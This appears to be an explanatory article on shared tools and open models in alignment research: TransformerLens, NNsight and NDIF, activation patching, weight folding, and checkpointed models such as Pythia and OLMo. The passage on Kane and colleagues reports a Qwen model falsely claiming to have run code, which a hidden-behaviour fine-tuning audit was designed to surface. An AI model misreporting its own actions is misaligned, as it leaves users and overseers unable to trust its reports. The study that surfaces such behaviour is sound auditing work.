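# Shared tools, open models and released artifacts in cumulative AI alignment research

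## What one experiment needs in order to build on another

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Much of it appears on the Alignment Forum, a public website where researchers post and discuss technical work, often before publishing it in a journal or conference paper and sometimes instead of doing so. In its first years the Forum carried mainly essays, which included arguments about how advanced systems might behave, proposed definitions, and some mathematics. After 2022, reports of experiments on neural networks made up a growing share of its posts, and many of those experiments rely on the same few programs and downloadable models.

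Critics of the essays complain that such work does not accumulate, because each author tends to start over. One might expect experiments to do better, since two people can run the same program on the same model. Research is cumulative when later studies rerun, extend or correct earlier ones. If anything makes this possible, it is a stock of models, programs, datasets, definitions and other objects that several researchers can use in identical form.

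### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long arithmetic procedure that uses two kinds of numbers. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed after training, and a developer can save them in a file and publish it. The activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from a particular input to an output, so they change with every input. Running the network requires both the file of weights and a program that specifies which multiplications to carry out, and in what order.

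Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described in a way that suits people who want to take one apart. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each one reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so that at every token position there is a running total, the residual stream:

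$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{attention outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}$$

The last step, the unembedding, converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can delete one term, which is called ablation, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

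An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information between positions in the text. A head computes a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$, from the stream $x_j$ at each position. To update position $i$, it takes a weighted sum of those vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream there. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weights. The attention pattern $A$ is an activation, which the head computes for each text by comparing a "query" from position $i$ with a "key" from every position $j$ it may attend to. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and projects the results back into the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out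 of most of the models they analysed because they had made so little progress with them.

Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as the branch that looks for the mechanisms by which a network solves a whole class of problems. Its reverse-engineering approach is to break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal. For alignment, one such goal is to monitor a system for internal signs of dangerous behaviour that its outputs might not reveal.

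The best-known finding of this kind is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in transformers with two attention layers. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. A head in the first layer copies some information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Curie" contains information about "Marie". At the later "Marie", a head in the second layer uses that information to attend to "Curie" and raises its score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues checked this on sequences of random tokens repeated several times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

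### Rerunning, replicating, extending and correcting

Rerunning an experiment means repeating it with the original code, model and data and computing the same measure, so all of these must be available in full. A successful rerun shows only that the reported procedure yields the reported numbers. If the code has a bug, the rerun will produce the same wrong answer. Rerunning is more useful as a starting point for new experiments, because someone who can rerun an experiment can also change one thing in it and see what happens.

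A replication tests the same claim with new code, another model or new data. It does not require the original materials, but it needs a claim precise enough to test and a measure that also works in the new setting. Success suggests that the claim does not depend on one particular model or program. Failure is harder to interpret because the claim may be false, or it may hold for the first model but not the second.

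Extending a result means using it as the starting point for a new question, such as how the second head performs its search. The weights matter most here, because "head 20 in layer 21" identifies a component in one particular set of weights. If a developer trains the same design again from another random start, the head that does that job may be in a different position. A researcher who extends the result on a different model therefore has to find the mechanism again first.

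Correcting a result means showing that it was wrong and giving the right answer. This is the most demanding way to build on an experiment, unless the error is in the mathematics, where any careful reader can find it. If a critic uses different weights, data or measures, the original authors can attribute the disagreement to the difference in set-up. A critic with the same materials can point to the line of code or the badly chosen input that caused the error.

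Researchers now share four kinds of object that partly meet these needs. Public models supply the weights. Libraries of reusable code supply standard ways of reading and changing activations, and fixed names for the places in a model where this can be done. Trained artifacts are the products of heavy computation on somebody else's model. The main example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into parts meant to be easier to interpret. Public catalogues list what each component of a model responds to, so that two people can refer to the same component and look at the same evidence about it.

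### The position from 2020 to 2022

Most of this was already in place, on a small scale, for one image-recognition network. In 2020 Distill, an online journal of machine learning, opened a series of short articles called Circuits, whose contributors set out to examine the network InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one. The model and the tools were public. Alongside its article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google had released Lucid, a library for producing images that show what a neuron responds to, and notebooks that regenerated the article's pictures with one click. A tutorial for Lucid loaded InceptionV1 in one line of code. Another article began a catalogue by sorting all the neurons of the first five layers into groups.

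*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the introductory essay of the series, made claims that outsiders could test. Its main example was a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They drew artificial curves and recorded which neurons fired. When they rotated photographs, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the algorithm they believed the network used, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of changing its weights, and anyone who downloaded InceptionV1 could test such predictions. A post on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Zoom In*, recommended the essay because it made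 concrete claims that a field might build on.

Olah and colleagues were less optimistic about the field, writing that interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge the results. Choosing InceptionV1 gave the participants a common object of study but did not settle how to judge results.

It is difficult to say how much outside checking followed. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the open chat group around the project had more than 600 members by January 2021, but people could join without checking anything. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) is better evidence. Gorton went back to the same network with sparse autoencoders, a method that nobody had applied to it in 2020. The original curve neurons left gaps, orientations to which no single neuron responded. Using the same kind of artificial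 curves as the earlier group, Gorton found directions in the activations, each spread over several neurons, that filled several of the gaps. Other directions closely matched the curve neurons already known. Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it offers examples rather than a systematic survey. It is still an extension in the strict sense, because the gaps were specific to one set of weights and only someone with those weights could have filled them.

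Gorton also ran into a problem that shows why public weights are not quite enough. Lucid depends on TensorFlow, a framework for building neural networks, and she used Lucent, another programmer's version of Lucid for the rival framework PyTorch. When she compared the two copies of InceptionV1, she found small differences in one normalisation step that significantly changed the model's behaviour. Two researchers could have loaded the same weights and studied different networks without knowing it. She fixed the code and submitted the fix to Lucent's maintainers.

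Interpretability research on transformers began under quite different conditions. Olah had by then moved to Anthropic, an AI company, which trained the two-layer models in *A Mathematical Framework* for that work and did not release them. The group used an internal tool called Garcon, which lets a researcher attach a function at a chosen point inside a model to read or replace the activation there. In a companion document, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained the design with code samples, but said the implementation was too closely tied to Anthropic's own models and computers to be directly useful elsewhere. They invited other laboratories to get in touch. The group did publish a library for interactive diagrams, a set of exercises, and the mathematics.

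So an outsider could check the derivations, look at attention patterns on the texts Anthropic had chosen, and learn the method well enough to try it on another model. Recomputing a figure was out of reach, and one of the figures was wrong. It showed how far each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head has written. For the route through the keys, the measure was

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

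where $W_{QK}$ combines the later head's query and key weights, $W_{OV}$ combines the earlier head's value and output weights, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. To save time, Anthropic's library changed the order in which it multiplied the matrices. That is harmless for some quantities, such as the trace, where $\text{Tr}(AB) = \text{Tr}(BA)$. It is not harmless for this norm. With

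$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

the norm of $AB$ is 1 and the norm of $BA$ is 0. The faulty figure showed the induction heads drawing on a single first-layer head. In the corrected one, which the authors published with a frank account of the mistake, two of them draw on a second head as well. The acknowledgements thank three readers by name for reporting errors, and what these readers had found was typing mistakes and broken links. Without the weights or the library, readers had little chance of finding the other kind.

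*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's sequel, did, however, include two outside replications alongside its own results. In one, Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory, had found induction heads in its own two-layer transformers. Redwood replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the first-layer head, a rule of always attending to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, the simple rule of matching one earlier token recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched pairs of tokens added a further 10%. Redwood thus both confirmed the earlier finding and measured how much of the induction head's effect the published description had left out.

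Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, looked for induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of public models, and found candidates in both. All he needed from Anthropic was a definition. The 2021 paper's definition was vague, as Olsson and colleagues admitted, and in the sequel they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score. Anybody can apply this test to any transformer whose activations they can read.

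Neither replication tested the paper's main claim, that induction heads account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads further into a text. Olsson and colleagues based this claim on 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations, and much of their argument depended on when the heads appear during training. An outsider needed snapshots of models at many stages of training to check the timing. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for the claim in large models as medium and correlational. They had also invited the two commentators, so the printed replications are not a random sample of what others found. The question is still open, and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) takes it up again, this time with public code and weights.

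Other laboratories do this too. In *200 COP in MI*, part of a series of open problems for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda remarked that laboratories often have excellent internal tools but rarely publish them. Nanda co-wrote both Anthropic papers. When he left the company to do independent research, he found plenty of public software for using and training models but very little for examining their insides, so he wrote TransformerLens.

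## Libraries for reading and changing a model's activations

PyTorch, the framework behind most public language models, already lets programmers read and change a network's activations as it runs. It treats a model as a tree of modules, with an attention module and an MLP module in each transformer block. A programmer can attach a hook to any module. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever the module runs, and it receives the module's output and can return a replacement.

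Plain hooks are awkward to share because their addresses depend on how the developer organised the model. The sixth block is `transformer.h[5]` in GPT-2 and `model.layers[5]` in Llama, Meta's family of public models, so anyone who wants to try an experiment on a second model has to rewrite part of the code first. Some of the most interesting values, such as the attention pattern, also often stay inside the module that computes them, where a plain hook can't reach them.

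### Hook points, caching and intervention

TransformerLens adds small modules, called hook points, at the places researchers usually care about. A hook point passes its input on unchanged and exists only so that a function can attach there. Each has a fixed name. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters the first block, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is the attention pattern in that block. The names and array layouts stay the same across models, so a reader who sees "head 4 in block 5" in a paper knows which slice of which array to look at.

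Users can read activations by caching them with `run_with_cache`, which runs the model on a text and returns the logits (scores for the next token) and a dictionary of activations keyed by hook name. Someone testing for induction heads can get every block's attention pattern from the cache after a single run. Connor Kissane used the library to partially replicate Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads, and TransformerLens lists the replication among its users' contributions.

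To change activations, the user calls `run_with_hooks` with a text and a list of pairs, each containing a hook name and a function. When the computation reaches that hook point, the function receives the activation and returns the value the rest of the model should use instead. After the run, the library removes the functions, so the next run uses the unaltered model.

### Activation patching

These two commands are enough for activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures how much the output changes. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) call this a standard intervention technique in *NNsight and NDIF*.

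Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The first is the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one. They have the same number of tokens and differ only at the country's name. A convenient measure is the logit difference, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". In code for TransformerLens, the experiment looks like this, with `pos` standing for the position of the country's name:

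```python
clean_logits, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompt)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, pos] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, pos]
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_prompt,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", patch)])
```

The model reads the sentence about Italy, but at the ninth block it finds, at the position of "Italy", the residual stream that it computed for "France". The usual score for the effect is

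$$\text{recovered effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the recovered effect is (1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that the patch did not change the logit difference, and a value of 1 would mean that it fully restored the preference for "Paris".

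Researchers learn little from one such score, so they usually repeat the experiment at every layer and position. Patching the country's position before the first block must give exactly 1, because the two prompts differ nowhere else. Patching the last position after the final block must also give 1, because the model computes its prediction from that activation. The other scores show where the information moves between those two points. A high score at one place shows that patching the activation there is enough to shift the answer, but the model may have other routes to that answer, and the scores from different places need not add up to 1.

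### One implementation for every model

TransformerLens originally had its own transformer class, `HookedTransformer`. Most public models come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts the weights and maintains a library for running them. For each model architecture, TransformerLens's developers had to write code that rearranged the Hugging Face weights to fit `HookedTransformer`, and add any features the class lacked. Every converted model then had the same hook points, so interpretability code written once worked on all of them.

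The conversion also rewrote the weights to make them easier to read. In GPT-2 and many other models, a normalisation step comes before each attention and MLP layer. It subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, giving a vector $\hat{x}$. It then multiplies each entry by a trained number from the vector $\gamma$ and adds one from the vector $\beta$. The layer's first operation is to multiply the result by a weight matrix $W$ and add a bias $b$. Since both operations are linear, a programmer can merge them:

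$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = (W\,\text{diag}\,\gamma)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\text{diag}\,\gamma$ is the matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. The matrix $W\,\text{diag}\,\gamma$ replaces $W$ and the bias $W\beta + b$ replaces $b$, which leaves the normalisation step with no trained parameters and does not change the model's output.

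For example, suppose a neuron has weights $W = (2, 4)$, and let $\gamma = (3, 0.5)$. The folded weights are $(6, 2)$, so the neuron depends three times as much on the first entry of the stream as on the second. Someone who looked only at $W$ would conclude that it depends twice as much on the second as on the first. Folding prevents this mistake and lets researchers compare weights in different layers without tracking a separate rescaling for each.

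After folding, some activations no longer match those of the original model. For $\hat{x} = (1, -1)$, the normalisation step returns $(4, -2.5)$ in the Hugging Face version and $(1, -1)$ in the folded version. The neuron receives −1 in both cases.

`HookedTransformer` made other changes by default. The next normalisation step will subtract the mean of the stream anyway, so the conversion removed the mean from everything a layer writes. A head that used to write $(5, 3, 4)$ now wrote $(1, -1, 0)$. This is valid only for designs whose normalisation subtracts the mean, and many newer ones don't. The conversion also centred the unembedding, which shifts all the logits by a common amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Finally, it moved the bias in each head's value vectors into the attention layer's output. Because the attention weights for a position add up to 1, that bias contributes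 the same vector whatever the head attends to:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j + b_V$$

None of this affects the France and Italy experiment beyond rounding error, because both runs use the same converted weights and a logit difference does not change when all logits shift together. Attention patterns and the values of MLP neurons also stay the same. But experiments that set an activation to zero can give different results in the original and converted models. If a researcher zeroes the normalised vector in the small case above, the neuron receives 1 in the original model, where only $b$ is left, and −5 in the folded one, where $W\beta + b$ is left. Zeroing an attention head removes its value bias in the original model but not in the converted one. Two people can therefore correctly ablate the same head of the same public model and report different effects. A classifier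 trained on activations from one version can also give different results when applied to the other.

### NNsight and experiments on remote hardware

TransformerLens requires a computer with enough memory to hold the model. Nanda considered this a modest requirement, since many open problems could be solved with a small model in a free online notebook. But it is a serious obstacle for the largest public models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues noted that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of graphics memory, so researchers have to split it over several machines and adapt their experiment's code to the split. They suspected this was one reason most of the 184 interpretability papers they surveyed had studied much smaller models than the best available.

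Their answer, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, was to separate the description of an experiment from the program that runs the model. They built NNsight, a library for writing experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs them. NDIF has funding from the US National Science Foundation.

NNsight does not reimplement anything. It wraps any PyTorch network, transformer or not, and exposes the input and output of every module under the names that the original developer chose. The user writes the experiment inside a block of code that begins with `trace`. With GPT-2, patching could look like this in the library's earlier versions:

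```python
with model.trace([clean_prompt, corrupted_prompt]):
    stream = model.transformer.h[7].output[0]
    stream[1, pos] = stream[0, pos]
    logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

Both prompts go through the model together, and the third line copies the stream from the first prompt into the second. When Python reaches that line, the model has not run yet, so there is nothing to copy. In the version the ICLR paper describes, `output` returned a placeholder, and each operation on a placeholder added a step to a plan. The model ran only when the block ended (deferred execution). To save memory, the program discarded every intermediate value the user had not marked with `.save()`.

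The plan is what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. They start from the model's own computation, which they write as a graph $C = (V, A, E)$. The nodes in $V$ are values, the nodes in $A$ are operations, and the edges in $E$ connect the two. The user's experiment is a second graph $C' = (V', A', E')$ of the same form. Two sets of edges join them:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

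A getter, an edge in $\mathcal{G}$, carries a value from the model into one of the user's operations, and a setter, an edge in $\mathcal{S}$, carries one of the user's values back into the model. In the patching example, a getter reads the stream at "France" and a setter writes it at "Italy". The combined graph must contain no loops, so a user can't, for example, edit layer 5 with the output of layer 10 from the same run, because that output depends on layer 5.

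One of the paper's demonstrations sets three neurons in the 17th layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie". Another copies the stream from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre" in the sixth layer, and the model then places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Each demonstration takes a few lines of code, and anyone with the public weights can run it.

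The intervention graph is only a description, so a user can save it as a text file, keep it under version control, or send it to another computer. NDIF keeps large models loaded on a cluster. A user who adds `remote=True` to the experiment sends the description there and gets back only the values marked for saving. Many users can share one loaded model because each edit lasts for a single run and users work on copies of the parameters. Anthropic's Garcon, by contrast, executed whatever code a researcher supplied, so sharing was unsafe and every user needed a separate copy of the model.

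NDIF cannot help with models whose developers keep the weights private, and these include the most capable models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that these developers could offer the same kind of access themselves without revealing the weights, and encourage them to do so.

### How the libraries compare in speed

In the same paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NNsight against the libraries TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit, the last from their own group. They ran activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from the indirect-object dataset, a standard set of examples for GPT-2, using one machine with four Nvidia H100 processors. They repeated each measurement 128 times. The times are in seconds.

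| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.15 | 4.53 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.14 | 5.74 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| NNsight | 3.53 | 5.99 | 0.073 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 8.99 | 20.63 | 0.205 | 0.332 |

They conclude that the libraries perform about equally and that users should choose by convenience. The one exception they mention is that TransformerLens took roughly three times as long to load models, probably because it was converting the weights. Their figures also show that it was nearly three times slower at patching GPT-2 XL, though the gap disappeared on the larger models, including Gemma 7B.

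They then used OPT, a family of public models in many sizes, to compare running NNsight on that machine with sending the same experiment to NDIF.

| Parameters | Loading locally | Set-up on NDIF | Patching locally | Patching on NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

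Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that NDIF shortens running times for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. That can only be true if running time includes loading the model, because patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size. A user who keeps the model in memory has to load it only once. With the 66-billion-parameter model, the local machine would have made up its 23-second deficit in fewer than 30 batches. So for a laboratory with its own H100s, the service offers convenience more than speed. It matters most to people who could not load the model at all, for whom a comparison with a local run is irrelevant.

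Petals, an older service, splits a model among volunteers' computers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of Petals and NDIF on identical hardware, with a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer for editing and then receive them back.

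Another test simulated between 1 and 100 people using NDIF at once, each requesting the output of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt of at most 24 words. The typical waiting time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the service then handled requests one at a time. These requests were very light, and a queue of people training classifiers on a large model would presumably move far more slowly.

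A service like this also determines which models its users can study. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) recruited researchers for a pilot in which they could have other models loaded on demand, and specifically asked for people interested in checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training. Researchers need checkpoints to test claims about when a mechanism appears, such as Olsson and colleagues' claim about induction heads.

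### TransformerLens 3.0

By the time the ICLR paper appeared, TransformerLens's common implementation had become a burden. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, described the problem that April in *TransformerLens 3.0*, his announcement of a new version (Larson, 2026). He calls the old arrangement a "beautiful design in theory" but writes that adding models was the library's biggest difficulty in practice, because each new architecture took a lot of programming. Any difference between the library's version of a model and Hugging Face's could hide a bug. The library fell behind the field, and requests for missing models piled up.

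The second problem is more serious for research. A missing model is obvious, but when a reimplementation differs slightly from the original, users get plausible numbers from a network that is not quite the one they mean to study. This happened to Gorton with the two copies of InceptionV1.

Version 3.0 replaces `HookedTransformer` with `TransformerBridge`, which wraps the Hugging Face model without changing it. Each architecture has its own adapter, which maps the modules of the Hugging Face code to a short list of standard parts: embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and block. The bridge then attaches the familiar hook points to those parts. At release it covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. The additions include Mamba, which doesn't use attention, and LLaVA, which takes images as well as text.

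TransformerLens has a new test suite that runs each adapter alongside the original model and compares their outputs. The project publishes a table showing which models have passed end to end, and contributors must put new adapters through the suite. Much of the suite is written for transformers, so it does not yet cover Mamba and related models, which have 81 separate tests.

NNsight and TransformerLens are now closer in design, since both wrap the original model. The main remaining difference is how they name modules. NNsight uses the names developers gave their modules, while TransformerLens provides uniform names, which someone must first write an adapter to support.

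### Changed defaults and old results

The bridge loads the raw Hugging Face weights. It does not fold the normalisation or centre anything unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the same processing as the old defaults. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this new default as the biggest change in behaviour, and recommends compatibility mode for any analysis that relies on the processed weights.

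New users benefit because their activations now match those of anyone who works with the Hugging Face model directly, through NNsight or otherwise. People with older code have to be careful. Version 3.0 renames many hook points, so that `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` becomes `blocks.0.hook_in`, but it still accepts the old names. If someone changes only the line that loads the model, the rest of the script still runs without errors. But the old name now returns the raw residual stream, whereas in GPT-2 the old library returned the centred one. If the script zeroes attention heads, its results may silently shift for the reason given above.

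A script that still calls `HookedTransformer` keeps the old defaults, at least for now. The maintainers have deprecated the class and will remove it in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page. Older papers depend on this class, but it is now one of the parts of the library least protected against new errors. In the *Contributing* guide, the maintainers warn that they have suspended its acceptance tests because the tests interfered with one another, so changes to it are "essentially untested" at that level.

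The safest way to rerun an old experiment is to install the library version it originally used, if that version was recorded. Naming TransformerLens without a version number does not identify the code that was run. The library was first called EasyTransformer, and its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* warned early users that some code had stopped working since the renaming. The piwheels listing *transformer-lens* shows 25 releases between June 2024 and June 2025. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer committed the project to semantic versioning, under which only a change in the first number of the version may break existing code. Version 2.0 also dropped a recently added feature for sparse autoencoders and referred its users to SAELens, a separate library.

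NNsight is updated even more often. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) lists ten versions between the end of September 2025 and mid-January 2026. One fixed a bug that overwrote attention masks when the library combined several prompts into a batch. Attention masks mark which positions are only padding, so the bug could have altered the activations for prompts of unequal length. Sharing the code exposed every user of the library to the bug, but it also let them all get the fix by upgrading.

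The mechanism has also changed since the ICLR paper. In current versions, the code inside a `trace` block runs as ordinary Python in its own thread and pauses at each requested value until the model has computed it, so users must request values in the order the model computes them. In the patching example above, `output[0]` was necessary because a GPT-2 block returned several items, the first of which was the stream. According to NNsight's current documentation, the block now returns the stream itself, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. The line that once copied a whole vector from France to Italy would now silently overwrite one number inside the France prompt.

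### Who maintains them

TransformerLens depends on very few people. Bryce Meyer maintained it through the 2.x versions and designed most of the bridge. When Meyer needed to step back, Larson, who had begun contributing only the previous autumn, finished version 3.0. Meyer's work on the bridge was once the subject of a $10,000 appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. Many other people contribute corrections and adapters, but somebody has to review them, and Larson's first task after the release was to work through the backlog.

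Larson is building a tool that he hopes will reduce the load. It uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft a new adapter from the identifier of a Hugging Face architecture. The comparison suite reduces the risk, since a draft that computes the wrong outputs will fail. At release, the bridge also had no settled way to spread a model over several graphics processors, which the larger models require. The old library's `HookedTransformer` had a setting for this.

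NNsight is supported by a university group and a federal grant, so it doesn't depend on one volunteer's spare time, though grant funding can end. The code for both NNsight and NDIF is public, so another institution with enough hardware could run its own NDIF server.

Both projects have kept releasing new versions. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026), a third-party package index, listed TransformerLens 3.1.0 by 30 April 2026, within two weeks of the release of version 3.0. TransformerLens's own count of supported architectures has since passed 50. The latest NNsight release is 0.8.4, and its files have signatures dated 23 November 2026.

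## Open-weight models as common experimental subjects

TransformerLens and NNsight are useful only with models whose weights are available, and researchers mostly choose from a few families. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop. So many people have studied its internals that there are published descriptions of individual attention heads. To study behaviour beyond GPT-2's abilities, such as following instructions, researchers use Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each of which comes in several sizes. Researchers who choose Gemma can also use Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for its activations.

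All of these are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. The term covers only the finished model, but some developers also publish checkpoints, training data and code, each of which makes new kinds of experiment possible.

### What each degree of openness permits

The final weights are enough for caching, ablation and activation patching. They are also enough for fine-tuning, in which a researcher continues a model's training on a small new dataset. A cheap and common method, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged, trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and adds their scaled product:

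$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The trained matrices make up an adapter, a small file that a researcher can publish separately from the model.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used LoRA to look for behaviour that a model shows only in rare circumstances. Other researchers had already searched for prompts that made a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters misbehave. They found some on which it claimed to have run code that it had not run, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behaviour while letting training change only a random fraction $p$ of the adapter. Another language model scored how strongly the behaviour appeared afterwards,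 and they compared this with the score after training the whole adapter:

$$R(p) = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training everything}}$$

At $p = 5\%$ the ratio was 0.64 for the invented code runs and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, so the model most easily picked up what it already tended to do. Anyone can repeat the experiment on the same weights. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so it remains unclear how useful it would be in practice.

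To study when a mechanism formed, researchers also need checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) examines when a model's activations begin to predict activity in one half of the human brain better than in the other. It uses ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, taken between one billion and about four trillion tokens of training. The asymmetry emerged together with the model's formal competence in language. Further experiments on two models from another family, Pythia, checked whether the result was peculiar to OLMo.

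Some developers also publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each of the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses these checkpoints from OLMo and Tülu, which let researchers see at which stage a behaviour changed. The paper lists a snapshot hash, a code that identifies the exact files, for every checkpoint downloaded. This is a sensible precaution, since the owner of a model on Hugging Face can replace the files without changing the name.

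Causal claims about training require the training data and code as well as the weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia models for this purpose at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Each of the 16 resulting models has 154 checkpoints, whereas each GPT-2 model has one. One Pythia checkpoint is from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 are at intervals of 1,000 steps. The eight models trained on each version of the Pile were given the same text in the same order, and a public script reconstructs the batch used at any step.

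When the training data has a fixed order, a researcher can rerun part of training with one change. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The altered models gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. The original and altered runs started from the same weights and used otherwise identical text, so the pronouns are the only plausible cause of the difference. Comparing two models trained on different datasets would have left many other possible explanations.

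The fixed order of the training data also let Biderman and colleagues test whether models memorise recent text best. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They found that such passages were spread evenly over training.

Pythia's models are small by current standards, and their training stops before the stages that produce an assistant. OLMo 3 covers those stages too. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released what they call the entire "model flow" for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including every checkpoint, the data, the code and the training logs. They did this partly because many researchers had reported gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers, on open-weight models whose earlier training data was secret. If that data already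 contained the test questions, even meaningless rewards could raise the scores as much as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed any reinforcement-learning questions that overlapped with OLMo's earlier data, so leaked answers cannot explain an improvement.

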